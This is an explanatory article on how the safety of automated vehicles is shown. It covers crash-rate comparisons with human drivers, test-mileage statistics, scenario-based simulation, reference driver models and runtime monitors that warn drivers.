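Many human drivers never report their crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and raises its benchmark for human drivers accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that the true figure may vary by city. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are on those outcomes.

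The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Bodily-injury insurance claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. Limiting the comparison to the latest cars made little difference, but the study did not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

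The most serious objection is that driverless cars often have no one inside to be hurt. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it. Among crashes above a fixed level of severity, Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of those involving human-driven cars but only 28% of those involving driverless cars. The figure for driverless cars with a passenger on board was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This affects how often a crash injures someone, but has little bearing on how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but a weaker one for serious injuries, because the claimed reduction in those is larger than the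 reduction in airbag crashes.

Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same city streets. The benchmark for human drivers would have to be more than five times their true crash rate to cancel an 82% reduction, and an outside body reached a similar figure using a different method.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it has too few miles. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles of human driving, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that the cars are no worse. The human death rate on city streets may also differ from the national rate, which includes motorways and country roads. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death makes a lower death rate likely, but only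 if fatal crashes have much the same causes as serious-injury crashes.

### Updates, new cities and rare weather

The zero-failure rule assumes that r stays the same throughout the test. But a self-driving car changes every time its developer updates the software, and the miles driven before an update only measure the earlier version. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions because each version alone would have too few to analyse. Its fleet added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would have to stay unchanged for well over a year to complete the 275-million-mile test.

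Pooling miles from different software versions is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before. The crash record cannot establish that, and a good average across versions could hide a fault in the newest one for months. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to check that the new version is at least as safe as the last.

Moving to a new city changes r as well. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without specialists on board in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and was also adapting its system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Denver has appreciable snowfall, unlike the five areas in the crash data. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) similarly point out that the record comes from city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance.

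A long driving record can provide little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and one mile in a thousand is icy. It has then driven 275,000 miles on ice. By the 3/r rule, this shows only that the death rate on ice is below about 1.09 per 100,000 miles, a limit a thousand times the human average for all roads. If the company moves the fleet to a city where one mile in twenty is icy, the overall death rate could be about fifty times the human average and still be consistent with the record.

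### Why disengagement counts are poor evidence

Because crashes are rare, people have looked for a more frequent event to count. For years California required companies testing cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, the times when the automation failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

A company's ranking by miles per disengagement depends heavily on where and how it tests. Suppose one company drives in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, while another drives on quiet suburban roads and tells them to wait. The first might report a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second one every 20,000, even with identical software. Companies also have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that wants a better number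 can choose easier roads or ask its drivers to intervene later, though intervening later makes the testing more dangerous.

A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. The driver may have prevented a crash, or the car may have been about to brake anyway. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulated what would have happened without the driver and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. The state's reports contained no such analysis. They also left out the cases in which the driver should have taken over but did not, which matter most for a car that relies on its driver. The people taking over were also trained test drivers, paid to watch the road.

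### Getting more from fewer miles

Before a car goes on the road, its developer has already learned something about it from design reviews, simulations and track tests. The zero-failure rule does not count any of this evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same engineers' mailing list, describes how a group of researchers reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

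Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require the engineers to state how likely they think every possible death rate is, which nobody can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers might state only that they have confidence c that the rate is at or below some low value r₀. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the car. With a target rate r and n miles without a death, the least favourable case puts all of the confidence c exactly at r₀ and all of the remaining doubt just above r. The confidence that the car meets the target is then at least

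c·e^(−r₀n) / [c·e^(−r₀n) + (1 − c)·e^(−rn)]

The death rate for human driving is 1.09 per 100 million miles. If engineers begin with 90% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is as low as a tenth of that, 76 million miles without a death bring them to 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If they begin with 50% confidence, they need 300 million miles, which is more than the simple rule requires. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the earlier evidence, and if that evidence is weaker than the engineers think, the result is wrong however carefully they count the miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that later work extends the reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

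Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, examined ten ways to reduce test driving, including Bayesian statistics. Another is to estimate how often a rare failure occurs from how often a more frequent event occurs and the chance that this event leads to the failure. In their example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after its software wrongly predicts a collision, and most wrong predictions don't trigger the brakes.

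As an invented example, suppose false braking must be rarer than once in a million kilometres. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes three million kilometres without false braking. If engineers can show that at most one wrong prediction in 100 leads to braking, wrong predictions only need to be rarer than once in 10,000 kilometres. Either estimate could be wrong, so each needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall. Even so, about 37,000 kilometres without a wrong prediction would be enough.

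The figure of one in 100 is the weak point, because engineers would often have to estimate it from recordings made with an older system and then show that the new system makes the same kinds of wrong prediction. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct the figure if the kinds of wrong prediction differ. They judged that each of the ten methods had substantial gaps and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The usual calculation gives test distances for Level 3 cars that nobody could drive, yet a draft international standard suggests that these cars need only about as much test driving as current Level 2 cars.

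Another of the ten methods uses redundancy. If a car has two separate ways to detect an obstacle and needs only one to work, engineers can test each to a much lower standard and multiply the two failure rates. Multiplying them is valid only if the two do not fail for the same reasons.

### When the system and the driver fail together

People often treat the driver as an independent backup. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system misses one of its limits once in 10,000 hours, for example by failing to recognise an obstacle, and that the driver fails to prevent a crash once in 100 takeovers. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 10,000 × 100 hours, or once in a million hours.

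Suppose that the system misses its limits because of fog, and that the driver, who cannot see through the fog either, fails once in five takeovers. Both then fail together once in 50,000 hours, twenty times as often as if their failures were independent, even though the system fails no more often than before and the driver is as good as ever in clear weather. The calculation should use the driver's failure rate in the situations where the system fails, which can be very different from the average over all takeovers. Even if fog causes only a tenth of the system's misses, both fail together about once in 345,000 hours, almost three times as often as the independent figure suggests. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility, where it is reasonable to suspect this kind of shared failure.

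The driver's failure rate may also depend on how good the system is. Bainbridge's argument about people who watch reliable machines implies that drivers will pay less attention to a system that fails less often. If engineers improve the system so that it misses a limit once in 100,000 hours, but its drivers relax until they fail once in ten takeovers, the system and driver will still fail together once in a million hours.

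Confirming that the system and the driver fail together only once in a million hours would take three million hours of driving without a joint failure. Measuring them separately is much quicker, requiring 30,000 hours for the system and about 300 takeovers without a failure for the driver. But those takeovers have to happen in fog, just after the system has missed something, and no company can responsibly arrange that on a public road.

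## Scenario tests and simulation

In a simulator, engineers can test a takeover in fog, just after the system has missed a lorry, as often as they like without hurting anyone. They can then repeat it with thicker fog or a driver who reacts more slowly. But they have to choose which situations to test, and the results apply to a real car only if the simulated sensors, roads and people behave like real ones.

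### From operating conditions to test runs

Engineers start from the operational design domain (ODD). The standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for writing one, with three main branches: scenery, such as lanes and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund and colleagues turned this taxonomy into a template that a computer can check. For example, the template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Their ODD is restrictive, meaning that it excludes any condition not listed. A permissive ODD includes everything except the listed exclusions, so if a developer forgets to exclude volcanic ash, driving in it counts as within the ODD.

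An ODD describes where the car may drive. To describe what happens there, engineers use three levels of description from PEGASUS, a German project on motorway automation. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car approaches a lorry that blocks its lane". A logical scenario lists the parameters, with a range for each. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it. The table shows the blocked lane as a logical scenario, with invented ranges, and gives the number of concrete scenarios as each parameter is added.

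| Parameter added | Values | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 60 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 8 |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 2 to 8 m/s², in steps of 1 | 56 |
| Share of the lane the lorry blocks | 20% to 100%, in steps of 20 | 280 |
| Visibility | 50 to 300 m, in steps of 50 | 1,680 |
| Height of the sun | 0° to 40°, in steps of 10 | 8,400 |
| Gap to a car ahead that hides the lorry, then swerves away | 10 to 100 m, in steps of 10 | 84,000 |
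| Driver's time from request to hard braking | 1 to 10 s, in steps of 1 | 840,000 |

At ten minutes each, the runs would take 16 years of non-stop work on a test track. If a simulated run takes 30 seconds, 1,000 computers could finish them in seven hours. But halving every step raises the total to about 63 million runs, and that covers only one functional scenario.

Engineers therefore leave parameters out, which can change the result. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured this effect for the three scenarios in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane ahead; in a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle; and in the third, the car ahead brakes. The researchers took examples of each scenario from drone footage of German motorways and simulated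 a following driver twice, once with the other car's recorded movements and once with a simplified version of them.

When the car ahead braked, the UN's simplified version missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. For cut-ins, treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly did the opposite, producing failures that did not occur with the recorded movements. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but a missed failure could lead them to approve an unsafe car. de Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

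### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, whereas much of safety engineering deals with component failures. For example, low sun can shorten the camera's range and give the driver less time to respond, even though every component is working as its maker intended.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the car handles them safely and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers have to shrink both the known-unsafe and unknown-unsafe areas. They can make a known-unsafe scenario safe by improving the car, or remove it by narrowing the ODD, for instance by switching the system off when the sun is low. They have to discover an unknown-unsafe scenario before they can do either. Nobody can measure the unknown area directly, but engineers can track how often tests and road driving still reveal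 scenarios they hadn't anticipated.

### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

The German VVM project, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, extended the PEGASUS approach from motorways to city streets. Its position paper (VV Methods, 2024) proposes reducing the ODD to "core scenarios", the smallest set of non-overlapping logical scenarios that represents the ODD well enough. Developers use the same set to look for hazards, design the car and test it, so each hazard they find already belongs to a scenario they will test. They run as many tests as possible in simulation and confirm the results with a smaller number on tracks and roads.

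The project describes its set of scenarios as "sufficiently complete". It supports this claim with a method for describing the elements of an ODD, a formal proof that it can generate a sufficiently complete model from them, and a check against real traffic for scenarios that the model lacks.

A formal proof can cover only scenarios that its vocabulary can describe. If the vocabulary contains only lorries, cars and pedestrians, engineers can prove that the list includes every combination of them and still miss a mattress on the road. The claim that the list is complete therefore depends mostly on a statistical check against real traffic. By the 3/r rule used for mileage, if 3,000 recorded encounters include no new type, engineers can be 95% confident only that the missing types together make up less than one encounter in 1,000.

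Waymo's engineers did a check of this kind before they started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how they began with the scenario list for the Phoenix suburbs and added city situations, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry. They then reviewed 419 simulated collisions from moments when a test driver had taken over and another road user had caused the conflict. The list did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers had not considered. The result does not mean that the list missed a quarter of ordinary driving, because these moments were unusually difficult, but the list was meant to cover difficult moments.

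One organisation can record only a limited amount of traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how European projects are linking scenario databases so that a developer can search them all at once. The developer selects scenarios that fit the ODD and divides them among simulation, track and road tests, which the UN's assessment method combines. To estimate the overall risk, the developer can then multiply three quantities for each scenario (how often it occurs, how likely the car is to crash in it and how much harm a crash does) and add up the results. Suppose a car meets a blocked lane once in 100,000 km, crashes in one of 10,000 such encounters, and seriously injures someone in one crash out of five. The blocked lane then contributes one serious injury per five billion kilometres. A missing scenario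 adds nothing to the total, so an incomplete list makes the car look safer than it is. Op den Camp and de Gelder regard choosing scenarios that cover the ODD as one of the largest practical challenges, and methods for measuring coverage are still being developed.

Engineers can also test with generic shapes instead of listing obstacles by name. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) replaced all possible obstacles with plain cubes. They divided the ODD into small sections, as Koopman and colleagues had proposed for cars, and tested a shunting locomotive in a virtual copy of a Munich freight yard, at midday in clear weather. The locomotive had to stop for any cube on its own track and drive past those on neighbouring tracks.

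In 56 runs with cubes of up to 3 metres, the locomotive's laser-based software reliably detected those smaller than 2 metres. It missed cubes of 2.5 and 3 metres, the larger roughly the size of a freight wagon, because its default settings did not group the laser points from large objects. An engineer who assumed that small obstacles are the hardest to detect, and tested only those, would have approved the software. The locomotive also stopped for cubes beside its track because its map used only 27 points to describe a 1.5-kilometre route. Testing with cubes took little effort and exposed both faults, but it cannot show how the software would respond to a dark, dirty lorry or to a trailer with open space beneath it.

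### Searching for failures

In most of the 840,000 runs in the table, the car either stops easily or has no chance of stopping. Adaptive stress testing looks for the cases in between. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) defines the method as a search for the most likely path to a failure. At each moment of a simulated drive, a learning algorithm chooses what goes wrong, such as an error in a sensor reading or a sudden movement by another driver. It earns a reward for causing a crash and loses points for choosing improbable events. It doesn't need access to the inner workings of the car's software.

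Suppose the car will hit the lorry in either of two cases. In the first, its camera loses sight of the lorry for four seconds in a row, with a one in ten chance each second. In the second, the car ahead swerves away very late, which has a one in 1,000 chance. The four camera errors together have a one in 10,000 chance, so the algorithm scores the late swerve higher and reports it first. Lee also describes a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which would suit developers comparing new software with old.

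Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. But in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues found that it tended to produce unavoidable crashes and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the reward, the search found a wider range of useful failures. Kusano and colleagues argue that engineers cannot easily compare one software release with the next if the search chooses new scenarios for each. Waymo uses a fixed list of scenarios for this test and looks for unknown failures in other ways.

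A search can find a crash without showing how often it would happen on the road. Random sampling gives that rate but can take far too long. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), none of 10,000 simulated approaches to a slower vehicle ended in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision was 2.6 in a million, so random sampling would need about 390,000 runs on average to produce one.

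Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the exaggeration. If an event x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over N runs is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 on real roads is dangerously close, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Dangerous cut-ins are then 10,000 times as common as on real roads, so each crash they cause counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 100,000 simulated cut-ins produce 50 crashes, all in the dangerous cases, the estimated real-world rate is one crash in 20 million cut-ins. Random sampling would need a billion cut-ins to produce 50 crashes.

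Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan used artificial intelligence to choose which dangerous events to stage. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a real car on a test track surrounded by virtual traffic. The group trained the virtual drivers with dense reinforcement learning, which learns only from the moments when a crash is possible. The method cut the number of test miles by 99.99%. The crash estimate is only as accurate as the figures for real traffic. If engineers assume that drivers run red lights one-tenth as often as they do, their estimate of the resulting crashes will be one-tenth of the true number.

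The same group has since built an independent driving test around the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) combines a fixed set of scenarios, like those in a human driving test, with continuous driving through virtual traffic that is more dangerous than usual. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to Autoware, an open-source driving system. For cut-ins, the researchers used 11,701 recorded examples to work out how hard a car would have to brake, then chose more cases from the difficult end. They ran each case three times, and one collision was enough to fail.

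Autoware passed 6 of the 14 fixed tests. When pedestrians crossed the road away from a crossing, it hit them in 79% of cases. In the test closest to the blocked-lane example, where a stopped vehicle was partly in its lane, it had no collisions in 84 cases but often kept an unnecessarily large distance. In the virtual traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, a thousand times as often as human drivers. The drives in virtual traffic also revealed a fault that fixed tests would probably have missed. If another vehicle entered a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the car, Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed the fault.

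Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it and did not test its sensors. Autoware's success with the stopped vehicle therefore shows that it can respond to an obstacle it has located, but not that a car can recognise a lorry at 194 metres.

### Reference drivers

Some simulated crashes are unavoidable, so they are not evidence against the car. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests AI driving models by inserting an object into the car's path. At the shortest look-ahead time of half a second, even immediate braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in another. A perfect machine may also be able to avoid some crashes that no human could. Testers therefore also run the scenario with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a good human driver, and expect the car to do at least as well.

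The UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two such models. The first represents a "competent and careful" driver, who notices a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently at an early stage, or harder if a crash is imminent.

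Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American cars fitted with cameras, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. The competent and careful driver model typically braked half a second later than the human had, and crashed in three cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

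Every human driver in the sample had avoided a crash, because the researchers had selected near-crashes. This selection makes the humans look better, but probably not by much, since only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes. A car that only matches the first model could therefore crash where ordinary drivers do not. The second model could set too strict a standard by treating a crash as preventable when no reasonable person would have braked in time. Olleja and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that neither model measures urgency. The first model takes the same time to respond however quickly the other car moves across.

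The choice of model can matter even more when the car ahead brakes. de Gelder and Op den Camp ran four models of a skilled, attentive driver through the same 4,820 simulations, some of which began with 0.2 seconds between the cars. A model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) crashed 6 times and the Fuzzy Safety Model 15 times. The competent and careful driver model crashed 1,303 times, and a model built from another clause of the regulation 2,202 times. These last two don't account for the deceleration of the car ahead and brake too late. A two-second threshold would also be too late for the lorry in the blocked lane. At 100 km/h, a driver who began braking two seconds away and took 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² would hit it at about 26 km/h.

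UN officials have discussed treating the "competent and careful driver" as a general concept instead of a single formula. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. This would avoid imposing a poor model on every manufacturer, but it would also let a manufacturer help set its own standard.

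Waymo built a reference driver model called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly a surprising event develops, according to a formula fitted to real drivers who were watching the road. Waymo then simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, an advantage no human driver has. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON in more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups. To pass, the software could have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group, and it met this standard.

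*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts started by another road user, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON, Waymo's model of an always-attentive human driver, removed 84%. This is a demanding comparison, since no human is always attentive. But Waymo designed the car, the model and the simulator, and it chooses how fast the model responds. The collision tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

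These models can help judge how a car drives, but none of them describes a driver who has just looked up from a book. Simulating a handover requires a different model, based on measurements of people returning to driving from another task.

### Checking the simulator

Before each new driverless service, Waymo's engineers check its simulator by repeating about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a test track, using a real car and soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or further ahead, so that any error makes the car look worse than it is. Many of the simulations use sensor data recorded on a track, so they include real noise. Engineers can safely repeat only scenarios with soft targets, so they can't directly check a simulated motorway crash into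 a lorry this way.

Liu and colleagues checked the behaviour of simulated traffic instead. Their virtual human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically around other human drivers, but weaker evidence that they would react realistically to a car that stops in a roundabout for no visible reason. The European project BERTHA has developed models that represent more of the variety among human drivers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026).

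Testing end-to-end networks also requires realistic camera images. Liu and colleagues suggest using Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos, which can produce simulated sensor data. Cosmos is built on world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings how scenes develop and can then generate new scenes. An engineer could use a world model to create the blocked lane in fog, at dusk and in snow without building each scene by hand. Liu and colleagues also consider world models promising for simulating human behaviour over longer periods, but expect that closing the gap between simulation and reality will take more research.

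A generated lorry can look convincing to a person and still be easier or harder for a car to recognise than a real one. Ghalan and colleagues had this problem with the fog they made from a physical formula. Engineers can check a generated scene by recording a real one, generating a copy and comparing the distances at which the car first recognises the lorry. They can do this for a dry road at noon, but they have few recordings of lorries blocking a motorway in dense fog, which is why they wanted to generate that scene.

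## Monitoring the assumptions while the car drives

A car will eventually meet fog thicker than any its engineers recorded or generated. It cannot ask the driver to take over until it detects that an assumption has failed, so slow detection leaves the driver less time to respond. Software called a runtime monitor detects the failure by checking during the drive whether an assumption still holds, as ModelPlex does for the brakes.

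Suppose the broken-down lorry stands 300 metres inside a fog bank that cuts the camera's range to 60 metres. At 100 km/h, the car enters the fog 10.8 seconds before it would reach the lorry. If a monitor detects the fog within two seconds, the driver has 7.1 seconds to start braking hard. If the monitor takes eight seconds, the driver has 1.1 seconds. With no monitor, the car alerts the driver only when the lorry appears at 60 metres, which leaves 0.4 seconds. The fast monitor gives the driver more time because it reacts to the fog, which the car enters long before the lorry comes into view.

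### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitors compare current conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). A map position shows whether the car is on a motorway, and a rain sensor or thermometer gives some idea of the weather. The limits have to be numbers before software can check them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets such numbers for a car that parks itself. For example, rain is heavy above 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst of five classes of fog begins when visibility falls below 60 metres. The monitor feeds the current readings and measures of the object-detection software's uncertainty into a network of probabilities, then calculates how far to trust that software.

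They also used an algorithm to adjust the limits based on records of simulated drives. One of the resulting rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, accepts visibility of up to 2,615 metres and rejects anything clearer. No engineer would have written that rule, and it probably reflects gaps in the simulated drives. Someone should review learned limits before a car relies on them.

Written limits have a different weakness because conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often state a range for each condition but can hardly ever state all the ways the conditions affect one another. For example, if engineers have tested a car only on rainy days and dry nights, a list that permits rain and darkness also permits rainy nights, which nobody has tested.

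Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, build the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each record has an influence between 0 and 1 on any new condition, and the influence fades with distance from the record. If the influences are a₁, a₂ and so on, the new condition belongs to the ODD to the degree

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

Two records with influences of 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A rainy night is far from every record, so its score is near zero. The monitor accepts a condition if its score passes a threshold, which the engineers set according to how often they will tolerate a wrong rejection. Christensen and colleagues tried the method on an aviation problem, so its value for cars has not yet been shown.

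Both approaches need a way to measure the condition. If a car estimates fog using a camera that is itself obscured by the fog, the estimate may be wrong when accuracy matters most. A learned system can also fail well inside its ODD, such as on a clear, dry motorway at noon, and a monitor of operating conditions would not detect the failure.

### Unfamiliar images and conflicting evidence

Some failures inside the ODD happen because the camera image resembles nothing in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such images. One method trains a network to compress ordinary road images and rebuild them. Because the network wasn't trained on objects such as overturned caravans, it rebuilds them badly, and the large error triggers a warning. Another method turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. A third uses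 the driving network's confidence scores, although these are often very high even when the network is wrong.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of software that finds runways from the air, that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. A car could recognise a bright pink lorry and still miss an ordinary white one against a pale sky. They therefore separate detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting inputs on which the particular network will fail. Researchers have often used the same techniques for both, and developed most of them for software that labels a whole image. Far fewer exist for software that must locate each object in a scene, as a car's does.

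Other monitors check for contradictions. If the software classifies an object as a lorry in one frame and a bridge in the next, then detects nothing in the third, at least two of the three results are wrong. If the radar detects something solid where the camera shows an empty lane, one of the sensors is wrong, but the monitor may not be able to tell which. Radar also picks up bridges and road signs, so a car that braked at every such conflict would brake often. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on a detailed map. A mismatch may mean that the camera has failed, or only that the lanes have been repainted since the map was made.

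These comparisons don't help when both sources make the same mistake. For example, two cameras facing a low sun can both miss an obstacle in the road. A car with only cameras also can't check their results against radar.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports figures for both detection and false alarms, which is rare. Its monitor checks a running system against written requirements, and it caught 29 of 31 failures that the system had not noticed (93.5%). With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. In one test case, glare saturated a camera for about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres. The paper attributes one missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but a driver would get no warning whichever was at fault. The difference between verification and validation therefore also applies to the software that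 is supposed to check the assumptions.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. *Taming Silent Failures* calls this strong evidence of reliability, but calculates that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would be far too high for everyday driving.

### Predicting failures from earlier ones

Engineers can also train a monitor on past failures without identifying which assumption failed. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool made an early attempt at this in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018). They trained a network to drive from camera images, then recorded how far its choices differed from those of human drivers on the same roads. A second network learned to predict from the scene how large the difference would be, so that the car could warn its driver before a difficult junction. The difference is only a proxy for danger, since two drivers can choose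 different speeds and both be safe.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), working with BMW, developed a monitor using recordings of situations that a self-driving system had been unable to handle, including moments when the test driver took over. TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021) reports that the monitor could warn of such situations seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. Seven seconds is all the time available in the lorry example. According to NVIDIA, the tests used BMW's development cars on public roads, and the result beat earlier methods by more than 15%. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the work, said that "we completely ignore what the car thinks" and look for patterns in what actually happens.

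That was an unusual choice, because many monitors are designed to look for early signs of trouble in the driving network's internal activity. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) suggests that this may be unnecessary. It scored monitors by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. For a network that plans the car's path, a monitor of the internal activity scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. For a network that maps the lanes from camera images, a monitor of the internal activity scored 0.780, and one that used only the network's outputs scored 0.825.

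A monitor with a good score of this kind can still miss many failures. If the risk ratings of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that scores 0.924 catches only about 38% of failures when engineers allow false alarms in 1% of the successes. One that scores 0.868 catches about 23%. In the path-planning test, "failure" meant a large average error in the planned path, which is much more common than a crash and often harmless.

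*EvoEye* (2026) predicts crashes directly, by combining signals from several parts of the driving software to estimate whether the car will collide within a set number of seconds. It then searches a simulator for situations in which the prediction is wrong and uses them to improve the monitor. The search has to balance known weaknesses against new kinds of situation, or it keeps finding the same few mistakes. Engineers also have to choose the number of seconds. A longer horizon gives the driver more time but makes the prediction harder, because more can change before the predicted crash.

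All these monitors are trained on recorded or simulated failures, so a software update can make them out of date, just as it can a mileage record.

### Why most warnings would be false

Even a very good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because trouble is rare. As an invented example, suppose that trouble is imminent in one minute of driving out of 10,000. A monitor catches 95% of such minutes and raises false alarms in 1% of the rest. Over 10,000 minutes, it raises 0.95 correct warnings on average and about 100 false ones. The share of warnings that the driver needed is

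0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 9,999) = 0.0094

or about one in 106. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a false request roughly every other day and a necessary one about twice a year. By the hundredth false request, many people would have stopped putting the book down quickly.

The invented monitor is also much better than the ones Advani tested, and would score about 0.998 on the same bell-curve assumption. For half the requests to be necessary, false alarms would have to fall to one in about 10,500 minutes. Showing this with 95% confidence by the 3/r rule would take about 31,600 ordinary minutes (526 hours) without a false alarm, far more testing than the 100 clean runs in *Taming Silent Failures*.

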